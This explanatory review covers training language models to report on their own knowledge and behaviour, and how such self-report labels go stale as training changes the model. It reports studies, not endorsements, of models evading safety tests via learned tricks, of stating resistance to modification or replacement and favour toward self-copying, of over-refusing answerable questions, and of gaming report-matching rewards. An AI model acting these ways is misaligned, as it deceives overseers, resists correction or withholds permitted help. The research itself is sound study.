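# Training language models to report on themselves when training changes what they report

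## What is a model trained on when it is trained to describe itself?

A language model is a program that continues text. How it continues a given input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers and users often want to know beforehand whether a model will answer a question correctly, can do a task, or will refuse a request, and the easiest way to find out is to ask it. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own knowledge, abilities or behaviour that someone can check by running the model, such as "I can answer this", "70% confident" or "I would refuse".

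Models report poorly on themselves when they haven't been trained to do it better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did on nine behavioural tests and found a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation. Several research groups have therefore trained models to report on themselves. This training needs examples with correct answers, and because those answers depend on the model, researchers have to measure them. For example, they find out whether a model can name the capital of Burkina Faso by asking it. The result becomes a *self-report label*, the answer the model is trained to give about itself. The label is true of the model when it was measured, but the training then changes the model.

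The method developed into its current form in two papers from 2022. In one of them, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow its answer to an arithmetic question with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". They recorded GPT-3's answers to 100 questions of each type and labeled each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type, which produced about 10,000 training examples. They conceded that some of the labels were poor, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence just because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

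*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged before any answer is proposed. P(IK) depends on facts about the model, such as whether it would answer "Thomas Jefferson" when asked to name the third American president. Training can change that, but it can't change whether the answer is correct.

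### From answers to labels

Training a model to report what it knows starts with questions that have known answers. Kadavath and colleagues used trivia questions and sampled 30 answers to each from the model, drawing each answer with the probability the model gave it. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which together approximate a label of two thirds. They then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on this much smaller and more specific set of examples. They attached an extra output to the model to produce the P(IK) score, but the fine-tuning changed the whole model, including the weights that produce the answers.

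A coarser version uses the measurement to decide which questions the model should decline. *R-Tuning* (2023) trains the model to decline questions beyond the original model's knowledge. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which starts by running the initial model on every question. If the model's rate of correct answers to a question reaches a threshold, the original answer remains the training target. Otherwise, "I don't know" replaces it.

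Measuring ability takes more attempts, because a model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters five attempts at each mathematics and science problem. They used the results to label each problem SELF-SOLVE if the model should try it itself, or DELEGATE if the model should pass it to a stronger system. SELF-SOLVE required at least one success in five in mathematics and at least three in science, where the questions were multiple-choice and a model could guess correctly.

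The label depends heavily on the rule chosen. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 20% of attempts. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once about 67% of the time and at least three times about 6% of the time. It would therefore usually get SELF-SOLVE under a rule requiring one success and DELEGATE under a rule requiring three. Because the label records success under a stated procedure, later measurements are comparable only if they follow the same procedure.

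Yang and colleagues used the labels in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with its label, sometimes with a written rationale before the label, and training makes that text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at a rationale and decision, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward was +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not.

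A model's description of its own dispositions can be checked only against what the model does. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sets out the simplest check, which is to ask the model whether it would refuse a request, present the same request in a fresh context, and compare the prediction with the response. Observing the behaviour first and then asking about it produces training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran models on prompts, extracted a property of each output, such as whether a number was even or a choice favoured wealth, and then fine-tuned the models on 30,000 hypothetical questions about such properties. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on kinds of prompt absent from the training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

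Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, built labels from pairs of runs. They gave a model a request with a system prompt that assigned the user a role, such as fiction writer, and then the same request without the system prompt. A second model judged whether each reply was a refusal. If only one was, the label stated that the response would change without the role. They built similar labels for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to or flatter the user, by removing a hint at the answer and recording whether the model's choice changed.

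A developer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. Binder and colleagues trained Meta's Llama this way, while Guo and colleagues changed all the weights in their main experiments.

### Scoring the reports

Let θ be the model's current weights and q a question. Y_θ(q) is the measured fact, which is 1 if the model with weights θ answers q correctly and 0 if it does not. This property is called *answerability*. For a disposition, Y_θ(q) can instead record whether the model refuses. J_θ(q) is the model's report, a number from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The notation comes from *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Fu, Wu and colleagues study answerability. They ask the model whether it can answer q correctly and compute J_θ(q) as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes"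 and "no".

Studies often judge these reports by two measures. Reports are well *calibrated* if stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that a model is right on 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model that answers 65% of questions correctly and reports 0.65 for every one has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. The largest P(IK) model of Kadavath and colleagues, trained on trivia alone, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a story-completion test.

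Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that agreement between report and fact is a poor guide, because a model that gets 90% of questions right can score 90% by always saying "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer. In their tests of three commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement, at 91%, but it said "yes" to 96% of the questions. On a measure that corrects for this bias, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate, it came last with 0.68, behind OpenAI's GPT 5.2 at 0.94 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95.

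### Two sets of weights

Write θ₀ for the weights at the time of measurement and θ₁ for the weights when training ends. Ordinary self-report training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity small, where "loss" is any penalty for disagreement:

average over q of loss( J_θ(q), Y_θ₀(q) )

An honest report from the finished model has to meet a different standard:

J_θ₁(q) should agree with Y_θ₁(q)

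The training objective compares reports made with the changing weights θ to facts recorded at the starting weights θ₀. If the model gains or loses an answer on the way to θ₁, the recorded fact is not updated. The label is then a *stale label*, one that was true of an earlier version but is false of the *current model*, which is the model with the weights it has when it gives the report. Reinforcement learning does not remove this problem by itself. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the reward also compared each decision with the label from the starting weights.

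Researchers have handled this gap in different ways. Lin and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model's confidence against GPT-3's original answers, arguing that their training was unlikely to improve its arithmetic much. That assumption is reasonable for their task but would need to be checked for each new one. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues named the problem "dynamic conflict". A question becomes answerable during fine-tuning while its target is still "I don't know", so the model learns to refuse questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues train on old labels but sample new answers from every trained model for the evaluation, so that they judge its reports by what it can do after training.

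A false report can therefore have two causes. The model may have failed to learn the label, so that J_θ₁(q) disagrees with Y_θ₀(q), or it may have learned the label while the fact changed, so that Y_θ₀(q) disagrees with Y_θ₁(q). Guo and colleagues distinguish these by scoring the same reports against both the original labels and new labels measured on the trained model. Low agreement with the original labels suggests that the model failed to learn them. If agreement is high with the original labels but low with the new ones, the model learned the original labels, but they no longer describe it accurately.

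More examples and longer training help a model that has not learned its labels, but they do not correct a stale label and may reinforce it. Yang and colleagues observed this in one run, where a model fine-tuned on bare labels fitted the original labels better and better while its ability to solve the problems declined.

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions before training, and during training it loses 50 of those and gains 100 of the other 400, so it can now answer 650. Even if it learned the old labels perfectly, it will report that it can answer the original 600 and can't answer the other 400. It will be wrong about the 50 it lost and the 100 it gained, so 15% of its reports will be false. Its AUROC is 1 when measured against the old labels, but about 0.85 when measured against what it can answer now.

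Real learners also make mistakes. If this one had also mislearned 80 labels, including 20 on questions whose answerability changed, it would make 80 + 150 − (2 × 20) = 190 false reports. We subtract the 20 twice because those questions are counted in both the 80 and the 150, yet the two mistakes cancel on them and the reports are accidentally correct.

Accuracy before and after training does not show how many answers were lost, because new correct answers offset the losses. Someone who saw only a rise from 60% to 65% might conclude that at most one label in twenty needed attention. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count gained and lost answers separately, since remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point formally.

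A real case looks much like the invented one. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Qwen-2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a set of mathematics problems fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning, a drop of 6.5 points. The model went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 2.6%. Nearly 12% of the labels for those problems would therefore have changed.

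Some of any such count is noise. Harmon and colleagues note that if a model guessed randomly twice on two-option questions, 25% of the items would look "forgotten" even though it never knew the answers. They subtract an estimate of the changes due to guessing. Labels based on repeated attempts are also steadier, because a single lucky guess affects them less.

### Why the facts change

One cause is the self-report training itself, because the same weights usually produce both the report and the answer. When Fu and colleagues trained seven models only to judge whether they could answer factual questions, the models' accuracy on those questions changed by between −14 and +3 percentage points. The smallest model, which initially answered only 20% correctly, had the large loss, while accuracy in the other six held steady or rose slightly. Dispositions also shift. Binder and colleagues mention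 a small change in behaviour after training on self-prediction, and Blandfort and Pawar found that a model fine-tuned on records of its own behaviour partly describes itself as it was before the fine-tuning.

The other cause is any further training during or after the self-report training, such as training on new facts, mathematics or how to talk to users. This kind of training is meant to change what the model can do. Teaching facts to the same seven models from Fu and colleagues raised their accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. It was often worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, while the largest gains were in mathematics and logic. The labels most likely to be wrong are therefore an old "I know" about a cultural fact and an old "I can't" about a mathematics problem.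 *CapTrack* (2026), which followed models through training for legal and medical use, found the greatest deterioration in robustness and default behaviours, so labels for dispositions are no more reliable than labels for knowledge.

Training can change which questions a model can answer even when it adds no new information. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. Among questions where the model had given the right answer a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. This figure overstates how many labels became stale, since "I don't know" is as reasonable at 0.3 as at 0.2, but it shows that a narrow set of examples can affect answers to many other questions.

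The causes can be hard to separate in practice. The usual recipe for teaching "I don't know" mixes refusals with ordinary answers in a single run, so the model learns to report and to answer at the same time. The causes still call for different precautions. If a developer puts all the self-report training into an adapter and switches the adapter off while the model answers, learning to report cannot change the answers. This does not protect against a later *knowledge update*, which is further training that changes which questions the model can answer. Unless someone measures the model again after such an update, its reports can stay true only through *tracking*, that is, by changing correctly when the model's knowledge or behaviour changes.

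## Do self-reports keep up on their own when training changes the model?

Since a model's answers and self-reports usually come from the same weights, training that changes the answers might update the reports too. If so, a model that had just learned the capital of Burkina Faso would say that it knows it, without further training. Fu and colleagues tested this by training seven models on facts alone and then asking them which questions they could answer.

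### Training on facts

Six of the models were different sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and the seventh was Meta's Llama 3.1. The training examples were ordinary questions with answers and contained no self-reports. At each stage, Fu and colleagues compared a model's reports with the answers it gave at that stage, so a fall in AUROC means the updated model's reports fit its own answers less well. They then trained the updated models to judge whether they could answer, and the last column shows the result.

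| Model | Correct answers before → after fact training | AUROC before | AUROC after fact training | AUROC after fact training, then judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
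| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly after the fact training, but AUROC fell in six of them. Qwen2.5-3B lost almost all its ability to tell which questions it could answer. The other five falls were between 0.016 and 0.042, and two of those were in models whose reports were barely better than guessing before the training. With one run per model, a change of 0.02 could be noise. Results were similar in a separate set of runs that counted only exact matches as correct. The 3B model's AUROC again fell to 0.519, the 14B model's again held steady, and the 7B model did worse than in the table, falling from 0.735 to 0.592.

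AUROC measures only how well a model ranks questions. The error rates that Fu and colleagues publish also let us calculate how often each model answered "yes, I can answer this", which shows the mismatch more clearly. Qwen2.5-7B went from 53% to 60% correct, but its "yes" rate fell from about 66% to 51%. The Llama model also became slightly more accurate but answered "yes" less often. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose the most, by 12 points, but it still answered "yes" to only about one question in six. After training, it answered "yes" to 14% of the questions it could answer and 18% of those it could not. In the 1.5B, 14B and 32B models, the "yes" rate rose roughly in line with accuracy, although the 1.5B model's AUROC of 0.494 means that it did no better than chance at identifying which questions it could answer.

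Following fact training with judgment training raised AUROC above its starting value in every model, while accuracy stayed within a point of its new level. The updated models could therefore learn to judge their new knowledge, but fact training had not taught them to. Judgment training doesn't always work, however. Two Llama 2 models stayed at an AUROC of exactly 0.500 after every kind of training, even though they learned the facts. In one run with Llama 3.1, judgment training after fact training left the model answering only 8.6% of questions correctly. Halving the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, raised this to 73.5%.

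Fu and colleagues suggest that answers and judgments depend on different parts of the network. They located the judgment with causal tracing, which involved corrupting the model's representation of a question's subject, restoring the original values one layer at a time, and checking when the original "yes" or "no" came back. Recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way up the model's stack of layers, whereas earlier work had placed factual associations about one third of the way up. Training on facts also changed the early and middle layers more, while judgment training mostly changed the late ones. If the late layers use signals from the earlier ones to produce the judgment, fact training could change the signals without changing how the late layers use them. This fits the results but is still a conjecture. The location held across six wordings of the question, tested on 40 samples,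 but Fu and colleagues caution that it depends on the prompt and the intervention and does not prove that a separate mechanism exists.

### One large update

The clearest failure came from a single, heavier update. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for five passes over 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 1,000 others. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4% on the training questions but fell from 67.2% to 54.6% on the held-out questions, where AUROC also fell from 0.688 to 0.519. When asked whether it could answer a question, the trained model almost always output yes, even for the many questions it could no longer answer.

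A developer can also estimate confidence without asking the model, using the probability it assigns to its own answer or the agreement between several sampled answers. Both measures come directly from the current model's outputs, but they also predicted correctness poorly after the update. The AUROC of answer probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541. A measure of whether sampled answers agreed in meaning reached only 0.567, and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, reached 0.526. EliCal, a published adapter trained to estimate confidence, scored 0.810 on the original model and 0.644 on the updated one, although the adapter also changes the model's answers. Fu and colleagues think the update shifted the probabilities and sampling behaviour that these methods rely on. A confidence estimate taken from the updated model can therefore still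 be poor, because the same probability no longer indicates what it did before the update.

The figure of 0.519 comes from one run and probably overstates the usual damage. Three repeats with a larger batch size (the number of examples the model sees between weight updates) averaged 0.627, still below the original 0.688. Held-out accuracy in those runs fell slightly further, to 52.1%.

The previous update damaged answers as well as reports, but the damage to answers probably doesn't fully explain why the reports failed. AUROC also fell, to 0.603, after a gentler update that left held-out accuracy at 67.9%, slightly above the start. That update corrected the wrong part of the model's own responses and trained only on those corrections.

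Fu and colleagues also tested an update without ordinary training. They used MEMIT, which calculates a change to selected weights so that the model stores a chosen list of facts, to insert 200 facts into a model. The share of corresponding questions it could answer rose from 3.5% to 64%, while AUROC on those questions fell from 0.594 to 0.553. The 0.594 is unreliable because the model had answered only seven questions correctly. The 0.553 rests on 128 successes and 72 failures, and it shows that the model's reports barely distinguished the questions it could now answer from those it couldn't. On the 1,000 held-out trivia questions, where editing barely changed accuracy, AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.709. At least in this experiment, editing a few facts seems to leave the reports about everything else mostly intact.

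### Old facts under new training

The drop in held-out accuracy, which makes old "I know" labels outdated, also occurred on datasets other than TriviaQA. After the same five-pass update, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 22.4% on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, and from 37.6% to 19.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But the score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the update had done no harm.

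Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked this kind of damage step by step. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies with each person's birthplace, employer and four other details, and tested them on new wordings so that repeating a memorised sentence would not count as knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within the first few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the models had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies into the new training helped the models recover later but did not prevent the initial collapse.

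The damage seems to come from how the network stores facts. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, hardly changed during fine-tuning, so Zucchet and colleagues suspected the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from names to details. They reproduced the main pattern in a tiny network without attention. New facts appear to overwrite parts of old ones. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this damage, so the number of unfamiliar facts in the training data is a better warning sign than the amount of training.

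The models also began giving confident wrong details about people they had never seen at the same stage of training when they began to learn real facts. This may help explain why a model that has just learned many facts claims to know others. The models were less confident on average about unseen people than about people in the training data, so their confidence could still partly distinguish the two groups.

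These models had only 44 million parameters, and their facts were unrelated to one another, so the collapse is likely to be more severe than in a large model trained on ordinary text. Harmon and colleagues, as described above, found mostly low to moderate forgetting in ordinary further training. But the small models show that timing matters, because a developer who measures a model early in an update may find it at its worst, and some of the labels recorded then will be wrong again by the end.

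### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Fu and colleagues distinguish two errors in a model's reports about whether it can answer a question. An *illusion* is when the model says it can answer and then gets the question wrong, and an *omission* is when it says it can't answer but would have been right. They measure the illusion rate among the questions the model gets wrong and the omission rate among those it gets right.

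How much harm each error does depends on what the report controls. If a system answers whenever the model says "yes", an illusion gives the user a false answer when a search or a human expert could have helped. An omission does less harm if the system has a fallback, because it only causes an unnecessary search or a call to a more expensive model. Without a fallback, the user misses out on a correct answer.

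Fact training lowered the illusion rate in one model and raised it in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the illusion rate fell from 51% to 36%, while the omission rate rose from 20% to 39%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would have given about 240 wrong answers and withheld 106 correct ones before training, compared with 144 and 234 afterwards. Someone who considers a wrong answer more than about 1.3 times as bad as a withheld correct one should prefer the updated model, even though its AUROC is lower. In the 32B model, the illusion rate rose from 62% to 73%, while the omission rate stayed at 8%.

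A model can also say "yes" to more of the questions it gets wrong even when its scores rank questions better. After fact training followed by judgment training, Qwen2.5-14B had its best AUROC, 0.830, but it said "yes" to 79% of the questions it got wrong, up from 50% at the start. The usual cut-off of 0.5 was now in the wrong place. A developer can correct this by moving the cut-off, but only after measuring the updated model to find the right place for it. Moving the cut-off does not help when AUROC is close to 0.5.

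### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Researchers who train models to decline questions ran into the same mismatch earlier, mostly as too many omissions. R-Tuning asks the model each training question once and sorts the questions by whether the answer was right. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) asks each question several times and uses the proportion of correct answers. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) also tailors its "I don't know" examples to the particular model. The trained models often refuse too many questions. Citing the last of these papers, Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy after such training fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

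They propose two explanations. The first, which they call static conflict, doesn't depend on the model changing. Two questions that look nearly the same to the model can receive opposite targets because it happened to get one right and the other wrong, and it then learns to refuse both. The second is the dynamic conflict described above, which comes from stale "I don't know" targets.

Their remedy, CRaFT, tries to predict which labels training will make outdated. In a rehearsal, the researchers first train a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that the model already answers correctly and with great certainty. They then measure the copy on the whole dataset. If the original model was right less than half the time on a question and the copy does better, they remove that question from the "I don't know" set. From the remaining questions, they pick the ones the model is least certain about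 as examples to refuse, and add some it answers correctly and with certainty, in a ratio of four to one. Finally, they train the original model on this selection.

The number of labels the rehearsal flags depends on the task. The 69% figure above was for MMLU. On TriviaQA, a rehearsal of the same size improved the copy on only about 12% of the questions that began below one half. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the gap. For MMLU, Zhu and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct letter, which registers even a tiny rise, while for TriviaQA they counted correct answers among ten samples. The learning rate for the TriviaQA rehearsal was also much lower.

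To compare methods they use a single score. Its definition is geometric, but it reduces to a simple formula:

score = R − W × (R₀ / W₀)

Here R and W are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and R₀ and W₀ are the percentages before it. Refusals count as neither. The weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one therefore depends on how good the model was before training. For Llama-3-8B, one wrong answer cancels about two right ones on MMLU, about four on an easier science test, and 0.7 on Natural Questions.

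With the older correctness-based method, this model answered 63.9% of MMLU questions correctly and 21.6% incorrectly, for a score of 20.4. With CRaFT, it answered 53.3% correctly and 9.6% incorrectly, for a score of 34.0. Correct answers therefore fell by 10.6 points and wrong ones by 12. Across two models and four tests, CRaFT produced fewer correct answers than the older method in seven of eight comparisons. The trade-off may be worthwhile, but it is hard to say that CRaFT fixes excessive refusal when it usually reduces the number of correct answers.

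The effect of the rehearsal alone is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues ran a version of CRaFT without it, and the full version scored better in six of the eight comparisons, but it also refused more questions in six of the eight. If stale "I don't know" labels were the main cause of excessive refusal, removing them should usually have made the model refuse less. The number of refusal examples stayed fixed, so the filter replaced the doubtful ones with clearer ones, which may have taught refusal more effectively. A direct test would make the trained model answer the questions it refuses and count how many it now gets right because of the training.

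The rehearsal is also limited as a forecast because it trains the copy only on correct answers, while four fifths of the examples in the real run teach refusal. The two runs may therefore change different answers. CRaFT makes its forecast once, before the real training begins, and never checks it against the model during that training.

In *GRAIT*, an overlapping group (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead selects examples by their gradients. An example's gradient shows how changing the weights would change the model's error on that example. If two examples have similar gradients, learning one also helps the model learn the other. GRAIT picks the "I don't know" examples whose gradients are closest to the average for unknown questions. It then gives more weight to those that would teach refusal on unknown questions without spreading it to known ones.

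GRAIT scored higher than CRaFT in seven of eight comparisons. With Llama-2-7B on MMLU, wrong answers fell from 36.4% to 27.1%, while correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. With Llama-3-8B, wrong answers fell by 2.7 points and correct answers by 2.9, so GRAIT's higher score depends on counting a wrong answer double. Across training examples, the gradient's push towards refusing unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its push towards refusing known ones. An example that teaches a model to refuse what it doesn't know will therefore usually also teach it to refuse some of what it does know, which may explain why excessive refusal is so persistent.

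GRAIT does not address staleness, though. It chooses more carefully among labels, but those labels all describe the starting model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it treats training as static and ignores how the gradients change during training.

### When descriptions of behaviour follow

Reports of dispositions have sometimes done better. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking or avoiding risks, without describing the behaviour in words. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models could then report the new tendency with significant accuracy, even without examples of it in the prompt and though nobody had trained them to make such reports.

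A report of "risk-seeking" is coarse, and a model could get it right with a lucky guess. Plunkett and colleagues therefore instilled preferences that were harder to guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, which set how much it counted for or against an option. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.

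To see what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues gave them 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights that best explained their decisions. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could not explain these correlations, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the original models answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

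Fine-tuning on behaviour alone changed what the models reported, mostly in the right direction. The reports correlated moderately with the weights (0.54), accounting for about 29% of their variation. Estimating five weights from only 50 choices adds noise, which explains some of the shortfall.

The contrast with factual knowledge may arise because the two kinds of training teach different things. Fifty choices by Macbeth all express the same five preferences, and the model only has to put that pattern into words to report it. Five thousand trivia questions have almost nothing in common except that someone confidently answers each of them. A model that generalised from them would learn that it answers trivia questions, so we would expect it to say "yes" to nearly everything. No one has tested this explanation, and it doesn't cover Blandfort and Pawar's model, which was trained on records of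 its own behaviour but still partly described its earlier self.

The experiment also leaves open whether a model can correct an existing report. The models presumably had no settled view of which condos Macbeth would prefer, so the new preferences had little to contradict. A stricter test would train a model to have one set of preference weights, check that it reports them, train it towards the opposite set and ask again. It is also unclear how the reports arise. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning may have instilled both the preferences and a tendency to state the right weights, without the model consulting anything about how it decides.

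Plunkett and colleagues then trained the reports directly. They fine-tuned the models on statements of the intended weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. After training on all 100 characters, the models also improved on 100 new ones whose preferences nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 respectively. The researchers used the intended weights as labels instead of the measured ones because they did not want to reward a model for reporting common-sense preferences that it had failed to unlearn, so the labels were slightly wrong about the model from the beginning.

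Their account of the new characters describes choices the models made before the training on reports. If that training also changed how the models chose, a comparison with the earlier choices would miss the change, and the reports could match preferences the models no longer had.

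## What happens when learning to report changes the behaviour reported?

Suppose a model reports that it refuses 60% of borderline requests but actually refuses 40%. Training can make the report accurate by changing it to 40% or by raising the refusal rate to 60%. A test that only compares the report with the behaviour after training can't distinguish these two outcomes.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two aims of training. Self-description brings the report closer to the behaviour, and self-alignment brings the behaviour closer to the report. A developer who aims for one can also get some of the other, because the same weights usually produce both the report and the behaviour.

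### Descriptions that change the model

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence in *Taken out of context* that training a model on a description can change its behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a chatbot and found, to their surprise, that it could then act like that chatbot without any examples in the prompt. They called this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from its training that is not in the prompt. They saw a risk that a model that had read about a trick for fooling safety tests might use the trick when tested.

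Self-report training also consists of descriptions. The developer uses "I decline questions about medication" as a label to record a measurement, but training on it may affect the model like any other description of a chatbot that declines such questions, and the model may begin to decline more of them.

Training a model on a description of itself can also change the preferences it states. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on dialogues that gave them a description of what they are, then asked for their preferences about being modified, replaced or copied. Some of the resulting models rejected changes to whatever they had learned to regard as themselves more often than the original models did, and some approved of copying themselves more often. This could happen even when the description contained no preferences or goals. But the models only stated preferences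 about hypothetical scenarios, without tools or a real environment, so the study doesn't show whether their conduct would also change. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that training on reactions can similarly affect beliefs.

### Closing the gap from both sides

The most direct evidence about conduct comes from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group at MIT. The researchers trained a model's stated rules to match its behaviour, and its behaviour to match its stated rules. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to state a rule for handling a category of requests, such as those that invite discrimination, and in a separate context gave it an actual request from that category. Eight "jurors", copies of the model instructed to favour different ethical theories, judged whether the response followed the rule.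 Their average verdict was the reward for reinforcement learning.

In explanation training, the reward changed only the rules, while a penalty held the responses close to those of the original model. Behaviour training did the reverse. In one example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" and to highlight minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model offered to help, even though its rule prohibited promoting discrimination. After behaviour training, the model refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. The jury's score rose from 0 to 1 in both cases.

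To test the rules, Pres and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and write requests that the tested model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The original model refused 36% of them. After explanation training it refused 92%, and it still answered 99% of the requests that its rule permitted. Behaviour training mainly affected results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. It also made the model refuse 10% of harmless requests, up from between 1% and 3%.

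It is less clear that the behaviour moved towards the stated rules. Gemini also predicted how the model would respond to 400 new borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rule. We calculate from Pres and colleagues' published scores that, after explanation training, seeing the rule raised Gemini's accuracy from 73% to about 95%. After behaviour training, the model was easier to predict without the rule, with 78.5% accuracy, but seeing the rule lowered accuracy to about 72%. Pres and colleagues think that the original rules were too vague to follow closely, so training the model to satisfy them made it more cautious in general. A comparison model, rewarded for responses that a judge endorsed without seeing any rule, did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the test with Gemini's invented requests.

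The explanation-trained rules have a weakness too, because a rule can be consistent with everything a model does and still leave out what a user most needs to know. When a user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant "ultimate control" over product priorities, the model wrote it. Its rule for requests about human control over AI excluded credit card hacking and descriptions of suicide methods, which had nothing to do with the request. The jurors gave this rule a perfect score, even though they had instructions to reject irrelevant rules.

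A simpler experiment needs no judges. Pres and colleagues taught the model to produce sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state that chance. For 40 of the others, its statements matched its own flips poorly, with an R² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than naming the average chance every time. Explanation training rewarded statements that made the model's flips more likely, while a penalty kept the flips near their earlier pattern. R² rose to 0.65 on those 40 coins and reached 0.64 on ten coins left out of this training. The model could therefore learn to describe its behaviour without anyone telling it the right numbers.

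### Which one should move?

Whether the change is a problem depends on what the report is for. If a developer wants to find out how often a model gives in to flattery, a change in behaviour during training is a fault because it alters what the developer is trying to measure. But if the report is a commitment, such as a promise to ignore irrelevant hints, the developer wants the behaviour to change to match it.

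Reports of ability are less symmetrical, because a model can make "I can't answer this" true by answering wrongly, but can't make "I can answer this" true just by claiming it. Some rewards would favour answering wrongly to match the report. If the model's behaviour changes in this way, it gets worse at answering questions.

The main argument for wanting movement in both directions starts from how models ordinarily learn. Standard training scores each output separately. It can therefore miss a problem that appears only when someone compares outputs, such as a model that changes its answer to match each user's opinion. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues propose adding a score φ for how well related outputs fit together. In its simplest form, training would maximise

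ordinary objective + λ × average of φ

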